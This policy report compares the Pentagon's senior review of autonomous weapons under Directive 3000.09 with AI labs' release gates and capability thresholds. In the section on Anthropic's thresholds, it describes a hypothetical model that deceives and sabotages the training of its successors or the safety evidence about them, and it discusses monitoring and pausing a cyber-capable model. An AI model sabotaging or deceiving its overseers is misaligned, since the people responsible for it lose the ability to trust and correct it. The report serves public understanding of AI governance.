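# Pentagon approval of autonomous weapons compared with AI labs' release gates

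## What the two kinds of approval are

Since 2012, the United States Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 has required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops use them. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have written their own rules for deciding whether to release a new model to customers and with what safeguards. These rules include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

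An approval gate is a decision point that a project may not pass without the consent of named people. How much a gate matters depends on what happens when those people want to refuse. Suppose a hospital's chief surgeon wants to buy a surgical robot. The purchase needs the signature of a safety officer who reports to the hospital's board, and the finance office will not pay without it. The officer finds that the emergency stop is too slow and declines to sign. The surgeon can appeal only by arguing the case before the board, and the hospital cannot buy the robot in the meantime. This review is binding because it can stop or change a project against its sponsor's wishes and is hard to bypass.

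At a second hospital, the safety committee meets a week after the surgeon has signed the contract for the robot. Its members read the manufacturer's brochure and ask sensible questions, but the hospital will get the robot whatever they find. This is a formal review, meaning one that people carry out, or that exists on paper, but that has no power to change the outcome. The two kinds of review can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a long run of approvals may mean either that sponsors bring only sound projects to a strict reviewer or that the reviewer cannot refuse.

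### The Pentagon's directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. It was the first formal policy on autonomy in weapons that any country had adopted, according to Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2022. Some weapons, such as missile defenses, could already fire on their own. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive's stated purpose was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive listed human error, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure.

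An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Examples would be a missile battery firing on a friendly aircraft misidentified as an incoming missile, or a strike on the right target that does unacceptable damage around it. In the current directive's glossary, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

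From here on, this report quotes the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved that January to replace Carter's version. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was still under way in late July, and the deadline fell in early September.

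Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon that no exemption covers needs approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. It needs approval again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use rather than for tests or exercises. In this second round, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The two rounds together are called the senior review.

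The directive's central standard applies to more weapons than the senior review does. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), called the word a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that judgment refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a stretch of sea known to hold only enemy warships may have exercised a good deal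 of judgment, even though nobody approves the individual shot.

Some other requirements are less flexible. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. Its interface must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. Engineers can test whether a weapon meets these requirements, but reviewers must judge whether the level of human judgment is appropriate, so that decision depends a good deal on who they are.

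The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people, including some military officers, believe it does one or the other. Allen quotes an army colonel working on defenses against drones, who said in 2021 that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement", and a four-star general who said the same limit was "well within our current policies" where the target was a person. Both were mistaken, and Allen adds that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in department policy. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

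The belief has persisted despite these corrections. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such rule. Misreading it can also hold back a project before any reviewer has looked at it. The colonel thought policy forbade him a kind of autonomy that was permitted, and that CSIS counts among the uses exempt from senior review.

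### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by what they leave the operator to do. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects for attack. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning, and a weapon can meet it without either. The Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone, circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on a match. According to CSIS, its manufacturer openly calls it autonomous.

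Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised. They too select and engage targets by themselves, but they are designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. One example is a ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. A supervised weapon is still autonomous, although people often speak as if it weren't.

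A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. It may do nearly everything else itself, including tracking the target, determining when to fire, and steering to impact. "Fire and forget" homing missiles are semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) also puts the drones that Ukraine sent against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 in this category. Their operators picked the target groups on screen, and the drones could continue after losing the radio link.

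A specific target group is something like one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, so an operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of a given type has not selected a target under the directive. Just Security describes a harder hypothetical case, in which a swarm of drones is sent against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones hunt down the separate tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

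The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on how a military intends to use it. Anduril, an American weapons maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", supervising a machine that can run the whole mission. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive described a human making the final call on each attack, which is semi-autonomous use. Both descriptions are possible because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers to what the weapon "is intended to" do. Since the category can't be determined from the engineering alone, someone has to declare the intended use, and the project's own sponsor is normally the first to do so.

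### The labs' safety frameworks

The AI companies' rules are newer than the Pentagon's and apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose products rather than weapons. The same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry. The companies worry that a sufficiently capable model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, or could act in damaging ways that its makers did not intend. A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules for its release gate, the decision on whether a model may be released and with what safeguards. In all three frameworks below, the requirements become stricter when a model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. The labs revise these documents often, so any claim about one of them needs a date.

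Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to make safeguards keep pace with what models could do. That version borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and set protections for each level against misuse and theft of the model. A substantially rewritten third version took effect in February 2026.

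OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The framework is meant to track abilities that could create new ways to cause severe harm, and to have safeguards ready before OpenAI releases a model with those abilities. The 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's other policies cover lesser harms, including most of what people complain about in chatbots.

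Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, revised it in February 2025 and published a third version that September. The company describes ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to that harm, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. It tests its models at intervals and aims to detect when one is approaching a level before it reaches it.

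### A statute, a directive and a company policy

These rules differ in who can change them. Congress passes statutes, and only Congress can repeal them. They bind the Defense Department even if its leaders object. Directive 3000.09 ranks below statute. The department's leadership issues it, and it binds everyone in the department, from the service secretaries to commanders in the field. The leadership can reissue it without a vote in Congress. The president set a rewrite of the directive in motion by signing the June 2026 memorandum.

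Congress's legislation on the directive has so far mainly required the department to report on it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10, 2026, would go further and write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the standard much harder to remove, but NOTUS points out that the draft does not say what that judgment would look like.

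A safety framework has the weakest standing of the three. The lab writes it, interprets it and can replace it, although California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to such documents. If a lab departs from its framework, its employees are the first people in a position to object.

### Why compare them, and where the comparison is weak

Both kinds of reviewer work for the organization that wants the product and are under competitive pressure. The Congressional Research Service reports that defense officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, and AI companies make much the same argument about one another. Reviewers in both settings must also judge software whose behavior in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict from tests, and many of the people a bad decision would hurt have no say in it. The Pentagon's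 experience is worth studying because it has had such a review process for more than a decade longer than any lab.

The Pentagon buys weapons and uses them within a chain of command. Its reviewers can find out what a weapon is for, where it will operate and which targets it will be used against. They can require training for its operators, and an officer who uses the weapon outside its approval is disobeying an order. An AI lab sells a general-purpose product to strangers. Its reviewers cannot list all the uses, so they ask what the most dangerous users could do with a model. Once the model is on sale, they rely on filters, monitoring and terms of service.

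A lab that delays a release loses revenue, and the people deciding often own shares in the company. The Pentagon's three officials don't lose revenue by delaying a weapon, though the contractors and the military service behind it may press them hard for approval. Lessons about who signs off, at what stage, and what a sponsor can do after a refusal should transfer fairly well between the two settings. Lessons about evidence transfer less well because a weapon has a stated mission to test it against, while a general-purpose model does not.

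In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for that. Anthropic was acting as a supplier setting terms for a customer, and its refusal was not part of either approval process. Claude was already on the market, and no weapon containing it is publicly known to have gone before the three officials.

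## What sets off a review

Directive 3000.09 excludes some weapons altogether and exempts others from the senior review. The labs' frameworks impose few requirements on a model until someone concludes that it can do something dangerous. Whoever first classifies the weapon or assesses the model may therefore decide whether it goes ahead, before any reviewer has seen it.

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart to help program offices decide whether a weapon needs the senior review. The chart applies once someone proposes a weapon, or a modification of an existing one, for formal development or fielding. In the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work. In smaller ones, it begins after the preliminary design review, by which time engineers should have worked through the riskiest parts of the technology. A laboratory can therefore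 build and fly an early prototype without asking the three officials, but it can't give troops the prototype for a real operation without asking them, because the Department of Defense counts any operational use as fielding, however the service bought the weapon.

### Weapons the directive does not cover

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for instance), mines, unexploded ordnance, or anything that isn't a weapon system. Most of these exclusions are easy to understand, since an ordinary artillery shell doesn't select targets and an unarmed surveillance drone doesn't engage them.

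The exclusion of mines and cyber capabilities is harder to explain that way, and the directive gives no reason for it. A sea mine that detonates when it senses a hull has arguably selected and engaged a target without an operator, and malicious code that spreads between machines can do something similar in a computer network.

A weapon exempt from the senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements. Its developers must test it under realistic conditions, obtain a legal review and give operators clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A system outside the directive is subject to none of its requirements, including the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the rules on testing.

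A project can cross this boundary partway through. An autonomous patrol boat that carries only cameras is outside the directive. If the navy then mounts a machine gun on it and lets its software aim and fire, the boat becomes a weapon system and has to go through the chart. People disagree about whether software that only proposes targets to a headquarters is part of a weapon.

### The questions on the chart

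At one box on the chart, a project goes back to the ordinary purchasing process if an earlier senior review already covers the weapon or if the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. Under paragraph 1.2.d, which lists the four exempt classes, a semi-autonomous weapon is not exempt if it has any mode in which the military intends it to work autonomously. A missile with a setting for hunting for targets on its own therefore needs the senior review, even if crews expect to use the other setting nearly every time.

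The next question concerns operator-supervised weapons that defend places or vehicles with people in them. To qualify, the weapon must engage only materiel (equipment such as missiles and vehicles). It must also be for local defense, and the attack must be either time-critical or a saturation attack. Roughly, a time-critical attack arrives too fast for a person to approve each shot, and a saturation attack involves too many incoming weapons for people to handle at once. A launcher some distance from the base it protects can qualify if a network connects it to the base's defenses.

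A separate exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend drones, robotic vehicles and uncrewed vessels on operations. These weapons, too, may engage only materiel, but this exemption doesn't require the defense to be local or the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Read literally, it lets a supervised gun protecting a robotic boat fire at a slow-moving threat that a person would have plenty of time to assess.

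The last exempt class is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A jammer that finds hostile drones and cuts their radio links would be an example. Unlike the two defensive classes, this one doesn't require a supervising operator.

A weapon that fits none of these descriptions goes to senior review. If the officials refuse approval, the chart reads "Do not develop or field the system." The chart leaves out the waiver that the deputy secretary can grant for urgent military need.

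Every exemption for an autonomous weapon covers only materiel targets. An autonomous weapon intended to select people as targets therefore needs the senior review, whether it is defensive or offensive and whether or not an operator supervises it. The general who thought policy required a human decision before any lethal attack on a person was wrong about the requirement, but he was right that the rules treat weapons that target people differently. The distinction between people and materiel is not always clear, since an attacking aircraft is equipment but may have a crew. The exemptions make no separate provision for crewed targets.

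### Three weapons on the chart

A ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision is autonomous, but it needs no senior review because it fits the first defensive exemption. The missiles are materiel, the ship has a crew, the gun defends only the ship, and an attack leaves only seconds to respond.

Small changes would end the gun's exemption. It would no longer apply if the navy wanted the gun to pick out swimmers approaching the hull, because its targets would then be people. Nor would it apply if engineers removed the sailor's ability to intervene, or if the navy wanted the gun to search for drones over a nearby coast instead of defending the ship. On paper, at least, such changes can trigger a review even after the gun is in service. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber, must make sure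 that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption without specific approval.

Suppose the army wants a munition that flies to an area, searches for one model of tank and dives on any example it finds. The munition is autonomous because a model of tank is not a specific target group, even though the commander has used a fair amount of judgment in choosing the area, the time and the type of tank. No exemption applies, because the munition is lethal and isn't defending anything, so the army must get approval before formal development and again before fielding. Adding a video link and an abort button would make the munition operator-supervised, but the army would still need approval because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense.

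If reconnaissance shows that the search area contains only one tank formation, an officer could claim that choosing the area amounted to choosing the formation. The directive doesn't limit the size of the search area or give a test for resolving such a claim.

Finally, suppose an operator sees a particular tank formation on a screen and sends the same munition to attack it. This use is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a specific target group. The munition is exempt from the senior review if the army intends to use it only this way. If the army also wants to keep the setting for hunting any tank of that model, the munition needs the review, even though many of its missions would be semi-autonomous. Officials approve a weapon system with all its intended modes, not individual missions.

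Even in the formation attack, what gets hit depends on more than the operator's choice. A homing munition switches on its sensor near the target, and what it attacks depends on what the sensor can see at that moment. For such munitions, the directive relies on tactics to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in view are the ones the operator selected. The exemption therefore allows some error. In the Just Security case, reconnaissance spots a tank formation 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives, and the formation scatters in the meantime. A tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour can travel 10 kilometers in that time. According to the article, letting the swarm search for the separate tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice.

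The last two cases differ only in the stated intention, which is backed by training and tactics. A service can therefore avoid the senior review by promising to limit how it uses a capable weapon, and an inspector could not tell from the hardware whether the service was keeping that promise.

### When an approved weapon changes

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from the original's that it falls outside the scope of the original approval. This review is required before formal development and again before fielding. Turning an existing non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires review unless one of the exemptions applies.

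The enemy's actions can also set off a review. Suppose officials approve a munition expecting its targets to use smoke and camouflage, and the enemy then begins fielding convincing decoys that radiate heat. If engineers modify the munition to deal with the decoys, the army must consider whether the earlier approval still covers the modified version, because the expected countermeasures have changed.

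The word "substantially" is hard to apply to machine learning. Developers update a model by retraining it on new data, and they may need to do this often as the battlefield changes. In 2022, before the current text was written, Gregory Allen at CSIS asked whether every retraining would send a weapon back to the senior officials, and warned that an already difficult process could become insurmountable. He suggested that the officials approve the methods for producing new training data and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would need another review. Allen said that car regulators handle software updates in a similar way.

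The 2023 directive only partly addresses his point. It requires a new review for a substantial difference but not for minor changes, and it doesn't define "substantial" or mention retraining when it sets out this test. It also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The department wants software that can change quickly, and it wants a new review when the software changes a lot. Both aims are reasonable, but somebody has to decide when a long series of small updates has produced a different weapon. As a partial safeguard, any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing has to be tested to check that it hasn't degraded critical safety features, even when there is no new senior review.

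### The labs' capability thresholds

The labs' thresholds describe what a model would enable someone to do, or what it might do by itself. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds.

Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with consequences as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The model's help is measured against what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Without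 a fixed baseline, each new model would look like a small step beyond the last one, and none might ever count as a significant help.

A third threshold covers sabotage by the model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have broad access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and deceive well enough to make sabotage with catastrophic long-term effects plausible. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

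The remaining threshold is for automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. For the second condition, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without significant AI contributions, and also twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

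"Twice the rate" means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies effective computing power by 9. Doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 in a year (9 × 9), so a factor of 18 would fall far short. The July version also settled a dispute over whether the threshold is crossed if progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic would not consider it crossed, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI, because there would be less reason to expect runaway acceleration.

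OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. OpenAI's summary describes High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new ones. The biological levels resemble Anthropic's. High means meaningfully helping a novice create a known threat, and a model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In self-improvement, one sign of Critical capability is a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. This fivefold speedup is a higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling, although OpenAI also has a High level below it.

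Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about which dangers need a threshold. Anthropic has thresholds for four dangers, and cyberattack is not one of them, though OpenAI's models have come closest to the top of its scale in that category. OpenAI handles persuasion through other policies instead of a threshold. Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in the September 2025 version of its framework, alongside levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. A model that is unusually good at changing people's minds could therefore trigger extra safeguards at one company but not at another.

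### Which tests count, and when

A capability threshold can set off a review only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. Anthropic tried to specify the tests in advance until October 2024, when version 2.0 of its policy replaced preset tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. The company explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed frequently. In the current version, Anthropic says only that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

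*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, noted that OpenAI's rewritten framework did not discuss the details of the capability tests. Google DeepMind's periodic tests are meant to give early warning.

There are good reasons for flexible testing, since particular tests quickly become outdated as models improve. But it prevents outsiders from checking a result against a standard set beforehand. Anthropic (2026) conceded part of this in February, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold. The company said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage so as not to rely on those judgments alone.

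Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The 2026 policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A release does not automatically require a new report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public.

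A model that only Anthropic's employees can use is in scope for a risk report if the company determines that it could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those of models in an earlier report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is in scope automatically. If the company makes such a determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may be in use in the meantime. A model still in training and not yet in use is not in scope.

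OpenAI's framework covers new frontier models that the company plans to release. It also covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. Systems at the High level need safeguards before deployment, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for AI research. All three companies accept that a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, but they set different thresholds.

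### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI applied such a threshold to GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on experts' views. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

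A model reaches Critical in this category if it can, without human help, find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI confirmed in an update before the release that either condition was enough.

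Once OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it tightened security around the model, paused internal work with it that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Waiting for proof would have meant running a possibly dangerous model under weaker safeguards while the tests continued. A lab that wants to go faster could instead treat a threshold as uncrossed until tests show otherwise, so how a lab handles doubt can matter as much as how it defines the threshold.

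OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many tasks involving Astra remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert about a critical security boundary was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

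The threshold was only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down. The other was a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra had no part in that incident, and some of the restrictions on research began immediately after it, before the Astra finding. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". According to the April commentary, the framework defined the Critical levels when OpenAI published it in 2025 but did not yet specify the responses to them. In August 2026, the company was working out much of its response after the threshold had been triggered.

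OpenAI released Astra within the next five weeks. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI (2026) now said definitively that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Critical is the highest level in the framework, and reaching it changed the conditions of Astra's development and release but did not prevent the release.

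On September 29 OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the card. Under the Pentagon's rules, a new mission for an approved weapon can require a new review even when the machinery stays the same. OpenAI's framework has a rough equivalent, since it also applies when a significant change in deployment makes the existing safety reports out of date. OpenAI noted that dots were built on existing model and agent capabilities. That is relevant to whether Astra had become more capable, but an agent that runs continuously may create new opportunities for error or misuse even with the same capabilities.

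### Intended use and measured ability

The Pentagon can classify a weapon before it exists, because an officer can already describe the intended targets, the operator's role and the theater of operations. The first approval can therefore come before the expensive engineering begins. A lab may predict what a model will be able to do, but it can't measure those abilities until there is something to test. OpenAI's staff were already using Astra when the company reached its conclusion about the model, and it had to secure work that was already under way. A lab's trigger will therefore tend to come later in a project, when more money is at stake and some of the risk has already arisen.

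One advantage of measuring ability is that good intentions don't change the result. A model that can design a dangerous pathogen crosses the threshold even if its makers built it to help vaccine researchers. By contrast, a weapon's sponsor can change the answer on the Pentagon's chart by removing an autonomous mode from the plans, without changing the sensor or most of the code.

Each approach also misses dangers that the other would catch. The directive gives little weight to unused capabilities, although a munition now used only against chosen formations could select its own targets if its orders changed. The labs' frameworks give little weight to dangerous uses of ordinary models. A model far below every threshold could still cause serious damage if a utility let it operate a power station's controls. Anthropic's sabotage threshold, listed in a column labeled "Capability or usage threshold",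 covers some such cases because it depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model and what the model can access.

Because the two systems have different triggers, they can treat the same cyber ability very differently. Directive 3000.09 does not cover an AI system that finds and exploits flaws in enemy networks by itself, however destructive it may be. The three officials would not have to approve such a system under this directive, though other Pentagon rules may well apply. The same ability in a commercial model, Astra, put it at the top of OpenAI's scale.

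### Who classifies the project first

In both settings, the people who build or want the system usually make the first classification. A program office decides whether its drone is semi-autonomous, and a lab decides whether its new model is significantly more capable than the last one. Even honest ones have reason to interpret borderline cases in the way that lets them proceed, because a senior review takes time and may end in refusal, and a threshold finding may delay a lab's release. Contractors add to the pressure, and Just Security warns that they will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

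Mistakes can also be technical. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model try a problem several times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step before answering. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker than it is, and a weak result lets a release proceed. Anthropic disclosed the omissions and judged the risk of a seriously misleading result to be low. A weapon's sponsor has no equivalent test, but it can err by writing the statement of intended use too narrowly.

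Under the directive, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that the department's purchasing rules require a record of any decision that a weapon falls within an exempt class. Officials should make the record before formal development and again before fielding, whichever purchasing route they use. The second record is useful because a weapon can change substantially in between, and an exemption that was correct for the original design may not fit the finished product.

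A record gives a later investigator something to check and makes it harder for an office to claim that nobody thought about the question. But the directive does not require that the three senior officials see the record, that anyone outside the program agree with it, or that it be published. An office that wrongly exempts its weapon can therefore comply with the documentation rule and still avoid the review.

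The 2023 directive set up the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose tasks include advising whether a weapon needs the senior review. Its members come from the offices of the under secretaries, the general counsel, the testing director and the Joint Staff. The group gives this advice when a service or agency requests it, but program offices are not required to ask. It is therefore most likely to help offices that already have doubts, and less likely to help those that are confident but wrong.

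Anthropic's policy puts more of the reasoning in public. Its risk reports must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and readers can dispute the argument. The company acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. But for a model used only inside the company, Anthropic generally has to publish an analysis only if it finds that the model poses significantly greater risks. If it finds that the model does not, the policy does not require a separate public record of that decision. The Pentagon's rule is stronger here because it calls for a written record when officials conclude that no senior review is necessary.

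## Who reviews, and what they must be shown

A military service whose weapon needs the senior review sends its request to the under secretary for policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite of the directive, was directing that office when the new text came out, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Three senior officials then decide whether the weapon can go ahead. At Anthropic and OpenAI, one or two executives make the comparable decision, and they read reports written by the company's own staff.

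### Three officials at each stage

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, a weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it at both stages. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing, before fielding. Any one of the three can stop a weapon by withholding approval, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

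The under secretary for research and engineering oversees and evaluates developmental testing, the trials that engineers run while they can still change the design. Oddly, because the official changes between the two rounds, this under secretary does not sign the approval of the finished weapon, although a representative on the working group can still raise the test results.

None of the approvers works for the Army, the Navy or the Air Force, so a general who wants a weapon can't order them to approve it. But they all answer to the secretary of defense, which makes them less independent when the secretary wants the weapon. Some applicants also report to one of the approvers. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would judge any request from DARPA to begin formal development of an autonomous weapon. The directive doesn't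 require an approver to step aside in such a case.

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the officials in both rounds but has no vote. Its members, who include a representative of the chief digital and AI officer, must all be federal employees or active-duty service members, which excludes contractors and independent scientists. The under secretary for policy, who receives each application, also shapes the group's advice by assigning its chair and approving its charter.

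A service can also ask the group to identify problems that a weapon might face in the senior review and to advise on dealing with them. Early advice is useful because a flaw costs less to fix before the weapon is built, but it means that the same people may coach the service and then advise the examiners. It can also hide refusals, because if members of the group tell the navy that a design has no chance and the navy drops it, no senior official has to refuse it. Zachary Kallenborn, an outside analyst, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the group seemed useful but that much would depend on who sat on it and how the department used it.

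### Plans first, results later

The officials must verify seven points before formal development and seven before fielding. The table pairs the points that deal with the same subject.

| Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|
| The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow that judgment, as well as careful and lawful use. |
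| The weapon will complete engagements within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stop or ask for input. | No separate point |
| The design and the planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. | No separate point |
| The design addresses safety, tampering and cybersecurity, and minimizes failures. | Those protections are in place, and a monitoring regime can detect changes in environment, data and use that could cause failures. |
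| Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions. | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. |
| If the weapon uses AI, plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles. | If the weapon uses AI, its deployment and use will be consistent with those principles. |
| A preliminary legal review is complete. | A full legal review is complete. |
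| No separate point | Operators and commanders have, and use, adequate training and doctrine on what the weapon can and can't do. |
| No separate point | Trained operators can readily understand the interface, see the weapon's status, and switch functions on and off. |

In the earlier example, the army's munition flies to an area and searches for one model of tank. The munition isn't finished at the first review, so the army brings a design and an account of how soldiers would use it. The army has to show that a commander can set the search area and time limit, and that the munition will break off or ask for input if it can't finish within them.

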